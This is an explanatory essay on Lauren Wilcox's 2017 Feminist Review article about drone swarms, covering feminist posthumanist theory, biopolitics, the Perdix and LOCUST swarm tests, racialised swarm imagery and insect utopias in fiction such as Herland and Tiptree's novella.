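# Lauren Wilcox on drone swarms, insects and feminist utopias

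## The article and the ideas it uses

In the article *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect* (2017), Lauren Wilcox, a scholar of international relations and gender studies at the University of Cambridge, considers what feminist theory should make of drone swarms, weapons that behave like colonies of insects. A swarm is a group whose members follow local rules and produce coordinated behaviour without a central controller. Ants are the usual example. As Hälterlein explains in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025), researchers hold that a colony can quickly find the shortest route to food because the ants react to one another's odour trails, without any ant needing a view of the whole. Such group behaviour, which arises from the members' interactions and is hard to predict from their individual rules, is called emergence. In a drone swarm, many uncrewed vehicles coordinate with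 one another, whereas an ordinary fleet would need a pilot for each vehicle.

The article appeared in *Dystopias and Utopias*, a special issue of *Feminist Review* edited by Gina Heathcote and Helen Kinsella. The issue is dated July 2017, but the journal published the article on 13 October. Wilcox wrote about a weapon, while most of the other contributors wrote about fiction, film and television, including *The Hunger Games*, Margaret Atwood's novels and the comic *Bitch Planet*.

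In her abstract, Wilcox predicts that fighters will be understood as swarms that solve problems with nobody at the centre, whereas people tend to picture the military robot as a stand-in for one ideal, masculine soldier. She also expects these swarms to become "technologies of racialisation". Racialisation is the process of sorting people into races and treating them accordingly. She argues that the swarm is both a metaphor and a central way of waging war, and that the "terrorist" enemy appears as a swarm too. In fiction, she finds insect life shown as a horror (the Borg of *Star Trek*, *Alien*, *The Fly*) or a possible feminist utopia (Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*, a story by James Tiptree Jr.). She suggests that war by swarm might let people rewrite the old opposition of masculine and feminine as well as exploit it.

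Wilcox's article makes many claims in twenty-one pages, and they need different kinds of support. Anyone can check whether engineers borrow from insects, but whether swarms will sort people by race depends on how armies choose their targets, which nobody could have settled in 2017. Wilcox connects the two claims with ideas from feminist philosophy and the theory of power, which account for most of the article's difficulty.

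### Wilcox and "War Beyond the Human"

Wilcox's constant theme is the body. In her first book, *Bodies of Violence* (2015), she argued that scholars of international relations treat bodies as inert objects and so misunderstand political violence. Her cases were torture, hunger strikes and force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay, suicide bombing, airport screening and drone warfare. Two sections of the International Studies Association gave the book prizes.

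The swarm article belongs with a planned second book. In autumn 2017 Wilcox was a fellow at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, where she described a project with the working title "War Beyond the Human", organised around the drone, the swarm and the zombie. She argued that drone warfare doesn't fit the gendered categories that theories of war rely on, and that some of the anxiety about it comes from an old fear that man's creations, coded as feminine, will get out of control. She wanted to use the swarm to move past the standard feminist critique of war as masculinism, towards an account in which gender no longer attaches neatly to individual male and female bodies. She used the zombie to address race, as a figure for people caught between life and death, whom others treat as not human "but also not not-human".

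The book does not appear to have been published. Wilcox's staff profile, *Centre Director, UCCGS*, on the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies site, still describes it as work in progress. This is weak evidence on its own, because the profile also lists the 2017 swarm article as forthcoming.

### Feminist posthumanism and the figuration

Feminist posthumanists use "posthuman" to reject the self-contained, rational "Man" as the measure of the human and to stress people's ties to animals and machines, rather than to describe enhanced people or machines that replace them. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, the philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2016) describes this supposedly universal Man as a masculine, white, urban heterosexual with a family, who speaks a standard language and is a full citizen of a recognised state. A woman without papers in a foreign city doesn't fit several parts of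 that description, and on Braidotti's view she loses privileges and entitlements as a result, because "human" is a rank that confers them.

Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, gave the movement its best-known image in the 1980s with "A Cyborg Manifesto". The cyborg is part organism and part machine, and Haraway used it to question whether a firm line between the two had ever existed. A drone operator who sees through a camera on another continent is an easy example of a cyborg. *there are no extinctions in relations without bodies* contains the obvious complaint that Haraway blurs so many boundaries that no entities with a nature of their own remain. This is a serious worry for a theorist of war, because a theory that reduces everyone to one web of relations has trouble distinguishing the people who kill from the people who die.

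A second problem, closer to the subject of swarms, is that a belief in self-organising life carries no particular politics. In *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti writes that posthuman thought shares the assumption that living matter is vital and organises itself. Hälterlein finds much the same assumption in complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that none of them plans, and he traces it from there into military thinking about swarms. The same belief can therefore support a feminist challenge to the primacy of "Man" or a military's purchase of weapons. Braidotti accepts this much, since she does not treat the posthuman as liberating in itself and counts armed uncrewed vehicles among the horrors of the age. Wilcox notes the objection of critical race theorists and feminists that theories of the posthuman often quietly bring back the ideas of race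 and gender on which the old "human" rested.

Wilcox takes the term "figuration" from the same body of thought. In *Metamorphoses*, Braidotti (2002) defines it as a "living map" of where a person stands in relations of power, and insists that it is not a metaphor. Her examples are exiles, illegal immigrants, and people with no passport or too many. People at a border without documents are in a real place, under real laws, and some die because they are there, so their situation differs from exile as a novelist's symbol of modern loneliness. A figuration is supposed to keep that place in view while also offering a way to think about it.

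Wilcox stretches the term "figuration" to cover drones and zombies, which don't have a standpoint, at least not in the sense that an exile does. Her project description describes figurations as tropes that cross the divide between the material and the discursive, or between things and the ways people talk about them. An image then counts as a figuration if it shapes what people do. Suppose one commander thinks of the enemy as a pyramid with a leader at the top, and another thinks of it as a swarm. The first hunts for the leader. The second believes there is no leader worth finding, so he or she watches everyone and seeks to acquire weapons that can be everywhere at once. If armies do reason like this, the swarm is a figuration.

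### Biopolitics and necropolitics

Wilcox calls the swarm a mode of "biopolitical and necropolitical war", joining two accounts of power over life. The French philosopher Michel Foucault developed the idea of biopolitics in his lectures of 1975–76. In his account, older rulers made laws and punished those who broke them, with death if necessary. Modern governments also manage populations. They count births and deaths and try to improve general health. A vaccination campaign is a benign example. Officials study how a disease spreads through a population and act on the averages, considering individual patients mainly as members of that population.

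Foucault used racism to explain why a power devoted to fostering life would kill on a large scale. In Hälterlein's summary, a state that governs in this way ranks lives by their value to the whole, and the idea of race separates those who must live from those who must die. War can then seem like a kind of public hygiene that protects the rest of the population by killing some people.

The Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe thought this did not go far enough. In his essay "Necropolitics" (2003) he started from the slave plantation and the colony, where rulers had never shown much interest in fostering the lives of the people they ruled. Necropolitics is power that works by deciding who may be killed and, just as importantly, who may be exposed to death. One of Mbembe's cases is the Israeli occupation of the Palestinian territories. He describes an army wrecking water tanks, orchards and electricity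 supplies, so that people go on living under conditions that could kill them at any time.

Drone surveillance shows why Wilcox would want both words. Hälterlein, drawing on the cultural theorist Joseph Pugliese, describes how American drone programmes turn living people into "patterns of life", records of movement and habit that a system can class as killable or not. The surveillance uses a biopolitical method, gathering data on a population and looking for departures from the normal, but it leads to a decision about death. Pugliese argues that racial and gender bias enters at the sorting stage, and this is the most likely way a swarm could become a technology of racialisation. The same bias could enter any targeting system, with or without a swarm, so the insect part of Wilcox's argument has to add something more.

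### Becoming-insect

The addition comes from the much-quoted idea of "becoming-animal", which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari wrote about in *A Thousand Plateaus* (in English 1987). Murphy (2008) quotes their definition in *Considering Her Ways*, a study of insects in utopian fiction. One starts from the body, organs and functions one has, and draws out of them "particles" whose relations of speed and slowness are closest to those of the thing one is becoming. The process does not involve literally turning into an animal.

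In one of their examples, Robert De Niro walks like a crab in a film scene. He is not meant to be mistaken for a crab, but something of its sideways motion enters his own and changes the pace of the whole film. In another, an orchid's flower resembles a female wasp, and the male wasp that visits it carries off its pollen, becoming part of how the plant reproduces. Both have been drawn into a new arrangement, but no creature half wasp and half orchid will ever descend from them. Becoming happens through contact and alliance, not inheritance.

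Braidotti brought the idea into feminist philosophy. In *Metamorphoses* she gave a chapter to becoming woman, animal and insect, and placed it before one on becoming-machine. In her 1994 essay "Of Bugs and Women", she had already written about Clarice Lispector's novel *The Passion According to G.H.*, in which a well-to-do sculptor in Rio de Janeiro crushes a cockroach in a wardrobe door, stares at it for hours, and finally puts some of the white matter from its body into her mouth. The sculptor loses her confidence that she is a separate and higher kind of being, though she does not turn into a cockroach or act like one. Becoming-insect is a change, through contact with insect life, in how one lives and relates to others.

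Becoming-insect, then, differs from imitation, as when a child crawls about buzzing, and from the literal transformation of a horror film. It also differs from metaphor, because calling commuters ants describes them without changing them. Murphy keeps to these distinctions when he reads *Herland* and three other stories of societies run by women as cases of becoming-insect. He calls the stories thought-experiments and stresses that nobody should take them for blueprints.

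A sympathetic reviewer on the blog Jewish Philosophy Place doubts that the third distinction holds (*Metamorphoses & Trans-Human Becomings (Rosi Braidotti)*, 2016). He points out that Braidotti keeps a durable human self to the end of her book, and concludes that the most extreme of her becomings makes sense only as something theatrical or "figurative". He asks whether the aim is to become an animal or a machine, or just to find a better place beside them. The question is fair, and Braidotti's statement that a figuration is not a metaphor does not answer it, because it explains what she means by the word but does not show that anyone's life changes.

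Weapons pose the opposite problem. A rule borrowed from ants and run on a drone's processor moves a real aircraft, so the swarm is plainly more than a figure of speech. But engineers who copy ants are imitating them, and Deleuze and Guattari ruled out imitation as a form of becoming. By their standard, a drone swarm is not in itself a case of becoming-insect. The concept applies only if something besides the hardware changes, and the reader has to reconstruct what Wilcox might mean by that. She writes of "assemblages", arrangements of people, machines and signals that act together. Perhaps the becoming takes place there, when the one who fights stops being a single bounded person and turns into many small, replaceable, cooperating parts, some of them human. That would change what a warrior is, and it would explain why she sees the masculine ideal of the soldier at stake.

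Before Wilcox, Collignon had applied the idea to war in *Insect Technics* (2016), which discusses Safeguard, the American anti-missile project of the 1960s. Collignon saw a giant insect eye on each side of the project's pyramid in North Dakota. The drone swarm suits the concept better than Safeguard, which was one fixed installation that watched the sky, because multiplicity is part of the swarm's design. The swarm also suits the question in the title of Braidotti's later chapter, *Are bugs to nature as chips to culture?* (2009).

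### Double vision

Wilcox's method comes from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who in 1999 recommended a "double vision" that takes in both the power of a simulation and the physical things and bodies it needs to run. Hayles was arguing against the dream that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which a machine could copy and the body could then be discarded. One of her examples is the data glove, a device that lets a computer read the movements of a hand. The user seems to reach into a weightless world, but is also learning the stylised hand gestures that the computer can read, and the user's brain changes with practice. A full description of the glove has to include both this physical training and the virtual world that people wear the glove to enter.

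In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles describes computer-generated creatures made of jointed blocks that struggle towards a light or shove each other aside to get at a cube. It is very hard to watch them without seeing desire and cunning, although they are produced by a program that keeps the versions that score well. People respond to drone swarms in the same way. Admirers speak of intelligence and critics of a plague, but both are imagining a creature when the swarm is following a few rules about distance and direction. To explain that impression, someone using Wilcox's method would first ask which animal the designers modelled, what they left out of the model, and who gains when a budget committee sees a living thing on the screen.

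Hayles, in *The Condition of Virtuality*, observes that information has little effect in war until something can carry it fast enough. In Shakespeare's history plays, messages often arrive too late. Once the cables and transmitters are in place, people credit the information and forget the equipment. A drone swarm depends on batteries, radios, sensors and the factories that build them, as well as the people who write the rules and launch the aircraft. If the vehicles coordinate by radio, a jammer that delays their signals may leave them operating as separate machines. Calling the swarm "leaderless" also overlooks the people who chose its mission before the first drone took off.

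The material side also includes the bodies on the ground. In *Embodying algorithmic war* (2017), an earlier article about drones but not swarms, Wilcox discussed the killing of 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010. The crew of an American drone had followed a convoy for hours and mistaken its civilian passengers for fighters, and helicopters then fired on the vehicles. Wilcox argues that the turn to data and machine intelligence is itself a form of embodiment. In her account, the video feed, the software and the crew's own feelings together made certain bodies appear as targets. She therefore rejects the idea that data simply replaced human judgement.

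## The swarm as a weapon and as an image of the enemy

### How a swarm works

Scent trails lead ants to the shorter of two paths. Suppose one path from the nest to some food takes an ant one minute each way and the other takes two. A hundred ants set out without knowing which is shorter, and 50 happen to take each path. Every ant leaves scent as it walks. In four minutes, an ant on the short path makes two round trips and an ant on the long path makes one, so the short path ends up with twice as much scent. Suppose also that scent fades after four minutes, and that ants at the fork choose each path in proportion to its scent. About 67 ants now take the short path and 33 the long one. This leaves the short path with four times as much scent, so 80 ants choose it in the next round. The odds of an ant choosing the short path double every round, and two rounds later 94 of the 100 ants are on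 it.

Real ants behave less regularly than in this example with invented numbers, but they rely on the same feedback. A path with a small lead in scent attracts more ants, which increase the lead, and because scent fades, the colony can abandon old paths. Biologists call coordination through marks left in the surroundings "stigmergy", and Citizendium's *Swarming (military)* gives wasps' nest-building as another example. The mechanism can fail if a short path opens only after every ant has settled on the long one, because the short path has no scent and, under these rules, no ant will ever try it.

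Engineers in swarm robotics want the same kind of result from machines. They use many fairly simple robots that all follow the same few rules without a central controller. Each robot senses and signals only over a short distance. If the design works, the group survives the loss of some members and can grow without anyone rewriting the rules. The best-known rules for movement come from Craig Reynolds, a computer animator who wanted convincing flocks of birds on screen and published his method in 1987. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that come too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and moves towards the middle of the local group. Drones that follow these rules turn when their neighbours do, so a change of course by a few at the edge can spread through the whole group.

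A true drone swarm adapts as it goes and has no designated leader, according to an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks. The article contrasts such a swarm with an imagined group of 500 drones that keep perfect formation under one operator because they are following a script. Another article on the site uses the phrase "A deluge is not a swarm" to make the point that a large number of drones is not enough to make a swarm.

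### From RAND to Perdix

Two analysts at RAND, an American research institute that works for the Pentagon, proposed swarming as a military doctrine before drone swarms existed. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt (2000) defined it as deliberately striking from all directions by "sustainable pulsing of force and/or fire". Units wait far apart, converge on a target, hit it, scatter, and repeat. They divided the history of war into melee, massing, manoeuvre and swarming, in that order, with each form needing more information than the one before. They thought swarming had appeared only occasionally because armies couldn't communicate well enough to sustain it.

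Very few of Arquilla and Ronfeldt's examples involved robots. They wrote about Mongol horse archers, German submarines, and the British fighters of 1940 that took off from scattered airfields after a radar warning. The force they wanted to build was made up of people. A "pod" would have 40 to 45 soldiers in ten light vehicles, and three pods would make a "cluster". They supposed that ten clusters could fight an armoured division on at least equal terms.

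The two analysts took lessons from insects. Bees die after stinging, so they resembled missiles that a soldier fires and forgets. Ants can keep attacking through a whole campaign, which made them a better model for pulsing. But the analysts also warned that nobody could model military swarming closely on animals. They doubted that an army should work like the computer models of the time, in which autonomous agents follow simple rules with no hub. They thought somebody had to keep "topsight", a view of the whole campaign, while resisting the temptation to direct every unit.

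The US Navy applied the idea to machines. In April 2015 the Office of Naval Research, in *LOCUST* (2015), announced a programme called Low-Cost UAV (uncrewed aerial vehicle) Swarming Technology, with an acronym chosen to evoke a plague. According to Shephard Media's *ONR conducts swarming UAV demonstrations* (2015), the Navy had held demonstrations that March. A tube launcher fires small aircraft in quick succession, and they then share information so they can attack or defend together. The Navy said the swarm would "autonomously overwhelm an adversary", and planned to launch 30 aircraft from a ship the following year.

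A larger test followed in October 2016 at China Lake, California, where three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each about 16 centimetres long. In January 2017, the Department of Defense called it one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms and said the drones made decisions collectively. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office responsible, told reporters that the drones were "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain" and that they adapted to each other "like swarms in nature". The South China Morning Post reported his explanation that the swarm had no leader because every Perdix communicated with every other.

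That last detail fits ants badly, since an ant in the example above needs only the scent at its own fork. If each of the 103 drones exchanges information with every other, there are 5,253 pairs. Arquilla and Ronfeldt called this arrangement an "all-channel network" and considered it the hardest kind to sustain. The swarm wasn't leaderless in the political sense either. DroneLife (2017) quoted Roper's promise that "humans will always be in the loop". The name *Perdix* doesn't refer to an insect either, but is Latin for partridge.

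### The swarm as more than a metaphor

Wilcox calls the swarm "an animating materialist logic" and says, following Braidotti, that nobody should assume it is a mere metaphor. She claims that insects and swarms shape what people fund, build and do in war, as well as how they talk about it.

The best evidence comes from honeybees. In *Ecologies of Empire*, the anthropologist Jake Kosek (2010) reported that the American military had become the largest source of funding for bee research. It wanted new generations of bees that would respond to particular chemical traces, including those of plastic explosives, landmines, and the tritium used in nuclear weapons. Over the same period, Kosek writes, the Pentagon returned to the swarm as both a form and a metaphor while trying to redesign its battlefield tactics for the "war on terror". Strategists were therefore using the bee as an image while military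 funding changed the lives of actual bees, which is very close to what Wilcox means.

Kosek shows that the military used insects and that it used the idea of the swarm, but he doesn't establish that the idea drew on insects in any detail. Researchers who use bees to detect tritium want their sense of smell, which would be just as useful if bees lived alone.

*Zootechnologies*, a history of swarm research by the media theorist Sebastian Vehlken (2019), gives some reason to doubt that it did. Vehlken argues that reliable knowledge about swarms came from regular "deletions of nature". On his account, engineers could put swarms to use only once computer simulations had replaced direct comparison with animals. Reynolds's flocking rules fit this account well. He chose them because the result looked right on a screen, and a roboticist can use them without having observed birds.

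Military planners have also been selective in what they take from insect swarms. They kept the convergence from every side and the willingness to lose individuals but left out the gentleness, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt added a commander, which insect swarms don't have. When honeybees swarm, part of a colony is usually moving to a new nest, and Kosek found such swarms "often gentle, sometimes confused". Multispecies Salon, an art and anthropology project, quotes this remark in its account of Swarm Orbs, rolling robots that artists set loose among the book tables at an anthropology conference. The robots hesitated and wandered like toddlers, and the writer suggests that they may have been more like honeybees than the Pentagon's drones are.

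A defender of Wilcox would probably reply that an image can be false and still influence a great deal of spending. That is right, and it saves part of her claim. But the image that influences spending and software combines only a few insect habits with some computer graphics and a wish for cheap aircraft. Foster and Clapper therefore go too far in *Swim, Swarm, Strike* when they call biomimicry, the imitation of living things in design, the "underlying logic" of military innovation today. Cheaper batteries and better radios matter to a drone swarm at least as much as ants do. If nobody had mentioned insects, the builders would probably have written much the same flight rules. The buyers' requirements might have been different, because a buyer who thinks of each aircraft as a bee will more readily pay for one that doesn't come back.

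### Swarms in place of the robot soldier

Wilcox expects the future of war to belong to "warfighters understood as swarms", rather than to robots that each stand in for one idealised, masculine soldier. This view had respectable support in 2017. Robert Work, soon to be the US deputy secretary of defence, had written in 2014 that small robots would let a military deploy "massive numbers" of them and saturate an enemy's defences. DroneLife reported that swarms like Perdix might replace large, expensive drones such as the Predator. The interest has lasted. Hälterlein cites a count of at least eleven states that had announced military swarm research by 2021.

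Much of this support came from people with an interest in promoting swarms. In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, Patrick Crogan describes reports by Washington think tanks and the US Air Force as attempts to influence military spending. One of his main cases is *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report in which the analyst Paul Scharre urged the military to give up direct control of each vehicle and have "human controllers supervise the mission at command level". Crogan objects to handing killing over to an imitation of animal reflexes, because he thinks people ought to reflect on it. His essay is a philosophical criticism and doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, but it does show why even a large number of such reports is weak evidence that swarms will come to dominate.

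Wilcox's phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that drones will do the fighting, or that human fighters will become members of a swarm. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had the human version in mind. Three years after the RAND study, they complained in *Swarming* (2003) that some military thinkers treated swarming as a speciality of autonomous machines. They thought the serious work lay in reorganising people. Wilcox therefore has the support of two early and influential writers if she means human fighters, and of the engineers if she means drones.

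Her allies support her less on gender. She cares about the swarm partly because it might dissolve the single heroic soldier into many replaceable parts. The RAND plan would dissolve battalions and divisions, but it depends on junior officers "who can think in high-level ways" and on small units that know much of what is happening in the whole campaign. A lieutenant in a pod would have more freedom and responsibility than one in a tank division, so the soldier could still be a hero. The Perdix test also kept a heroic role, since pilots flew the three jets that dropped the drones, and the fighter pilot is one of the most idealised figures in American culture.

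An army can also buy swarms, large single drones and humanoid robots in the same year, and put the soldiers it already honours in charge of all of them. Wilcox's prediction is plausible as a claim about one important line of development. But to support a claim about what will replace the masculine soldier, it needs evidence of how armies recruit, promote and honour people once they have swarms, which a flight test can't provide.

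### Race and the enemy as a swarm

Wilcox's claims about race are that people picture the "terrorist" as swarm-like and that swarms will themselves racialise.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt pictured enemies as swarms before the attacks of September 2001. They described fighters of the Lebanese group Hizbollah converging on Israeli commandos, and suggested that al Qaeda might have been attempting "strategic swarming" when it bombed two embassies in Africa. They also wrote that smugglers "swarmed" drugs into the United States on the backs of illegal immigrants, which brings a theory of military organisation very close to the old language of infestation.

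Yet they used the same word for many others, including the Royal Air Force, the campaigners who won a Nobel Peace Prize for their work against landmines, and the Los Angeles Lakers. They approvingly cite a line in which the American colonists of 1775 come out of their houses "like angry bees" to shoot at British soldiers. They also compare Hizbollah's fighters to antibodies, which implies that the Israeli commandos are an infection. They treat al Qaeda as a doubtful case because it seemed to depend on Osama bin Laden's personal leadership. In this text at least, "swarm" describes a way of fighting that they admire and want their own side to copy.

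People use "swarm" to praise colonists as brave and resourceful but to insult migrants as pests. Insect language also had racial associations long before drones existed. The New Inquiry's *The Science and Spectacle of the Swarm* notes that beekeepers sort honeybees into races, including the Italian, the Caucasian and the feared "Africanized" bee, and adds that race is a biological reality for some animals in a way that it is not for humans. People have applied racial terms to bees and can turn those terms back on other people as insults.

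Feminist critics of biomimetics, the design of machines modeled on living things, use the example of the nano quadrotor, a tiny helicopter with four rotors that can fly in coordinated groups. They dispute engineers' claim that biomimetics is green and holistic because it takes lessons from nature. They argue that the field depends on a fixed idea of what nature is, commodifies Indigenous knowledge, and draws on racist metaphors of terrorists as swarms. They conclude that such machines help to shape the world, although their designers claim only to imitate it.

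This is a strong criticism of how engineers explain and justify their work, but it applies less to what the aircraft do. In a 2012 talk, Vijay Kumar, who builds them, said they could look for intruders or chemical leaks, carry cargo, help with construction, and map radiation. A quadrotor that measures radiation doesn't sort anybody by race, whatever metaphors helped its builders get funding. One that looks for intruders might, because someone or something has to decide who belongs in the building.

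One kind of evidence that a swarm weapon itself racialises, beyond the language around it, would be recognition software that mistakes civilians of one group for fighters more often than civilians of another. The weapon would then treat the groups differently because of how they look or live. Pugliese criticises algorithmic targeting for this sort of bias. To blame the swarm as well as the software, one would have to show that coordination between the drones makes the inequality worse.

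A swarm could amplify its software's bias through the same feedback that leads ants to the shorter path. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations and no fighters, but the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people it sees in the first and 1 per cent in the second, perhaps because its designers trained it on too few faces or habits from the first. Drones that divide their time equally will raise twice as many false alarms in the first neighbourhood. If 100 drones start out evenly split, share their alarms and redistribute themselves after each round in proportion to the alarms from each neighbourhood, the number over the first will rise from 50 to 67, then 80, and reach 94 after four rounds. The first neighbourhood will then suffer about 32 false alarms for each one in the second, even though each drone's error rates have stayed the same.

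This machine is hypothetical, and a sensible designer would limit how far one alarm can attract other drones. But it shows how the swarm itself could add to the harm, which Wilcox's prediction doesn't otherwise explain. Engineers could test this by running the same software on the same recorded scenes twice, once with the drones working separately and once with sharing switched on, and comparing the false alarms for each group. The Perdix demonstration can't help here, because the Pentagon reported how well the drones flew together, not whom they could recognise.

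Unequal exposure would be a second kind of evidence, and it could occur even if the software made no errors. Arquilla and Ronfeldt praise a tactic they call "blanketing", in which troops spread across a whole territory so that insurgents feel watched everywhere. Their cases are the American intervention in Haiti and the Mexican army's deployment against the Zapatistas in Chiapas, a state with a large Indigenous population. They thought that many Haitians welcomed the troops, and a population may prefer being watched to being left to armed gangs. But if governments kept swarms permanently over some peoples and never over others, they would be sorting people by where they chose to send the swarms. Wilcox's biopolitical and necropolitical war would also be easiest to recognise here. Deployment records would show the pattern, but one would have to check whether it followed race or only the fighting.

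Wilcox has already worked with evidence from a weapon's use, in her account of the Uruzgan killings in *Embodying algorithmic war*. A similar study of a swarm would need the video, the operators' conversations and the messages the drones sent one another, because those messages might be the only record of what brought them all to one street.

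## Insects in fiction and the feminist utopia

Few records of that kind exist, so Wilcox takes much of her material from fiction. Novelists and film-makers have long imagined meeting a swarm or belonging to one, and most have portrayed the experience as horrible.

### The Borg, *Alien* and *The Fly*

The Borg are villains in the *Star Trek* series and films of the late 1980s and 1990s. They capture people of many species, fit them with machine parts and join their minds into one, the Collective. A Borg "drone" injects tiny machines into a captive, whose skin turns grey within moments and whose race and gender become "irrelevant". The Borg grow in number mainly by conquest, not by having children. In these stories, the heroes lose their individuality and have to win it back. When the Borg turn Captain Picard into a drone, they gain his knowledge of his fleet and destroy it with one ship. Later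 his crew rescue a young drone who has lost his link to the Collective. They name him Hugh, and he begins to think for himself.

At first the Borg had no leader. The film *First Contact* (1996) gave them a Queen because the writers decided the main characters needed somebody to talk to, and in later television episodes she gives orders and even overrules the Collective. The change put a female figure at the centre of the enemy and gave the heroes a leader to kill, which suits a commander who assumes every enemy is a hierarchy.

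In *Alien* (1979), the crew of a commercial spaceship investigate a signal from an unexplored world. A creature fastens itself to a man's face and plants an embryo in him, which later bursts through his chest, grows to full size and kills the crew until only one woman, Ripley, is left. Some wasps breed in much the same way inside living caterpillars. The film takes pregnancy from women and forces it on a man as a fatal injury. The ship's owners want the creature and consider the crew expendable, and Ripley guesses that they want it for their weapons division.

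In the 1958 film *The Fly*, a scientist tests a matter transmitter without noticing that a fly has got in with him, and comes out with its head and one of its limbs. He persuades his wife to crush him in a hydraulic press. In David Cronenberg's 1986 version, the machine combines the genes of man and fly, so the scientist, Seth Brundle, changes slowly and watches it happen. His lover is pregnant and terrified of what she may be carrying. Near the end, he tries to merge himself, her and the unborn child into one body.

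Only the Borg behave much like a drone swarm. The 1979 alien hunts alone, and houseflies don't live in colonies. The two films evoke the disgust many people feel at the thought of an insect getting inside a human body or becoming part of it. That disgust helps explain why "swarm" works so well as an insult, but it explains little about how swarms coordinate.

### *Herland* and "Houston, Houston, Do You Read?"

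Charlotte Perkins Gilman, an American feminist, serialized *Herland* in 1915 in a magazine she wrote and edited. Three American explorers, Terry, Jeff and Van, find a country where only women have lived for 2,000 years. Terry thinks of women as things to conquer, Jeff wants to serve and protect them, and Van, the narrator and a sociology student, tries to be objective. The women capture the men, teach them the language, and ask about the outside world so patiently that Van has trouble defending customs he had never questioned, such as taking milk from cows.

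The country began when a volcanic eruption closed its only pass and the slaves then revolted. They killed their masters' sons and the old women, and the young women then killed the slaves. Later, one of the survivors conceived a child without a man. She had five daughters, each daughter had five more, and the next generation numbered 125. At that rate the ninth generation would have numbered nearly two million, so the women had to agree on limits. They have no kings, priests or aristocrats, and they raise children together, training the best teachers they can find for the work. Each woman still has her own name, character and work. When Terry marries one of them and tries to rape her, the women put him on trial and send him home.

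Alice Sheldon published the novella "Houston, Houston, Do You Read?" in 1976 under the pen name James Tiptree Jr. A solar flare throws three male astronauts about 300 years into the future, where a spaceship with a crew of women picks them up. An epidemic has left no men alive. Women have since reproduced by cloning the 11,000 survivors, and each woman learns about herself from the lives of her genetically identical sisters. They have no ranks, on the ship or on Earth. One crew member, Andy, looks like a young man but is a woman taking male hormones.

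The women give their guests a drug that makes them act on what they really think. Bud tries to rape a crew member, in an encounter the women have arranged to collect his sperm and add variety to their gene pool. Dave pulls out a gun and a crucifix and announces that he is in charge. Lorimer, the mildest of the three, helps to disarm him. The women still decide that men are too dangerous to keep alive, and Lorimer accepts their decision.

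### Murphy's reading of the utopias

Murphy reads both stories as cases of becoming-insect, and he starts with the male visitors' comparisons of women to insects. When Terry insists that women can't cooperate, Jeff tells him to look at ants and bees, and says that an anthill is really a nursery. Lorimer, listening to the women chat, thinks of ants twiddling their antennae whenever they meet. Murphy connects these remarks with research on why people dislike insects, and finds that critics object to utopias for the same reasons: the members seem mindless and unfeeling, too many of them live too closely together, and they don't need the rest of us. He also quotes the historian Charlotte Sleigh, who argues that Western men saw in the all-female ant colony everything they feared about modern life.

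Murphy's positive claim uses a distinction from Deleuze and Guattari. A "molar" identity is fixed and whole, and society already has a place for it, as with "man" or "woman". A "molecular" identity consists of capacities and tendencies that keep changing. Murphy thinks a hive involves both, because it draws individuals into a whole but can always divide and swarm off somewhere new. He says the women in Gilman's and Tiptree's stories serve their communities willingly without becoming the automatons that insects usually represent in popular culture.

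Murphy wrote about literature nine years before Wilcox and doesn't discuss drone weapons. He includes two novels that her abstract doesn't mention, Frank Herbert's *Hellstrom's Hive* (1973) and Stephen Baxter's *Coalescent* (2004). Wilcox describes the becoming-insect of *Herland* and Tiptree's story only as a "possible" feminist utopia, and she considers it alongside a weapon, so his hopefulness shouldn't be credited to her.

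His case is weaker for *Herland* than for the later books. The ant comparisons come from Jeff, not from the women, and when Gilman brings a real insect into the plot, it is a pest. As a child, Ellador, who later marries Van, catches a pretty moth and takes it to a teacher, who is delighted because the women have spent centuries trying to exterminate that moth to protect their nut trees. If becoming-insect requires contact with insect life, killing the last few moths works against it. In *Coalescent*, by contrast, Regina founds a secret underground order in Rome and deliberately models it on an anthill.

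### Can anyone separate the utopia from the weapon?

Since Wilcox puts the utopias and the drone swarm in the same article, a reader will want to know whether the hopeful use of the figure can be kept apart from the military one. The case that it can't, reconstructed from her abstract, has three steps:

1. The utopias value collective life without a ruler or a self-contained individual.
2. Armies want some of the same traits in their swarms.
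3. So whoever adopts the swarm as a figure must answer for both uses.

The first premise is right about rulers but only partly right about individuals. Tiptree's clones know themselves unusually well because they can read about lives so close to their own. They aren't self-contained, but each is still a distinct person. The society in *Herland* has no ruler, but that doesn't make it a swarm. Unlike ants, Gilman's women can consider what the whole country needs, and they discuss it and plan for it, including how many children the country can feed.

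The second premise has plenty of support. Multispecies Salon quotes an advocate of such weapons who wants networks of machines to fight as swarms that are "less engineered and more grown". The closest match in the fiction is Baxter's order, whose members are to know only what their tasks require, so that there is no leader to lose and another woman can replace any who fails. With a few changes, those rules could describe a drone swarm. But Murphy chose that novel, and Wilcox's own examples resemble drone swarms less closely. Gilman's women educate every child as fully as they can, whereas designers of cheap drones don't try to make each one as capable as possible. The women in both stories also decide what their cooperation is for, while armies make that decision for their drones.

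The third premise is doubtful, because a shared image is very poor evidence of shared politics. People with opposed aims often use the same images, and nobody thinks that the campaigners against landmines whom Arquilla and Ronfeldt admired for swarming are responsible for the Navy's LOCUST. Revolutionaries, strategy consultants, posthumanists and armies have all used the idea of swarming, and a 2021 paper on the subject for Brown University's *Political Concepts* calls this the idea's "political promiscuity".

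Wilcox can't rely on that defence as easily as Gilman can. If the swarm is more than a metaphor, as she insists, the utopia and the weapon share more than an image, and she needs to explain how they differ. A person who learns to feel like one part of a larger body might also be learning to fit into an air force. Collignon sees a similar danger. The media theorist Jussi Parikka had suggested that insects' ways of perceiving might open up a strange new future, and she replies that this kind of immersion can also draw people into a superpower's military machinery and "its swarm technologies".

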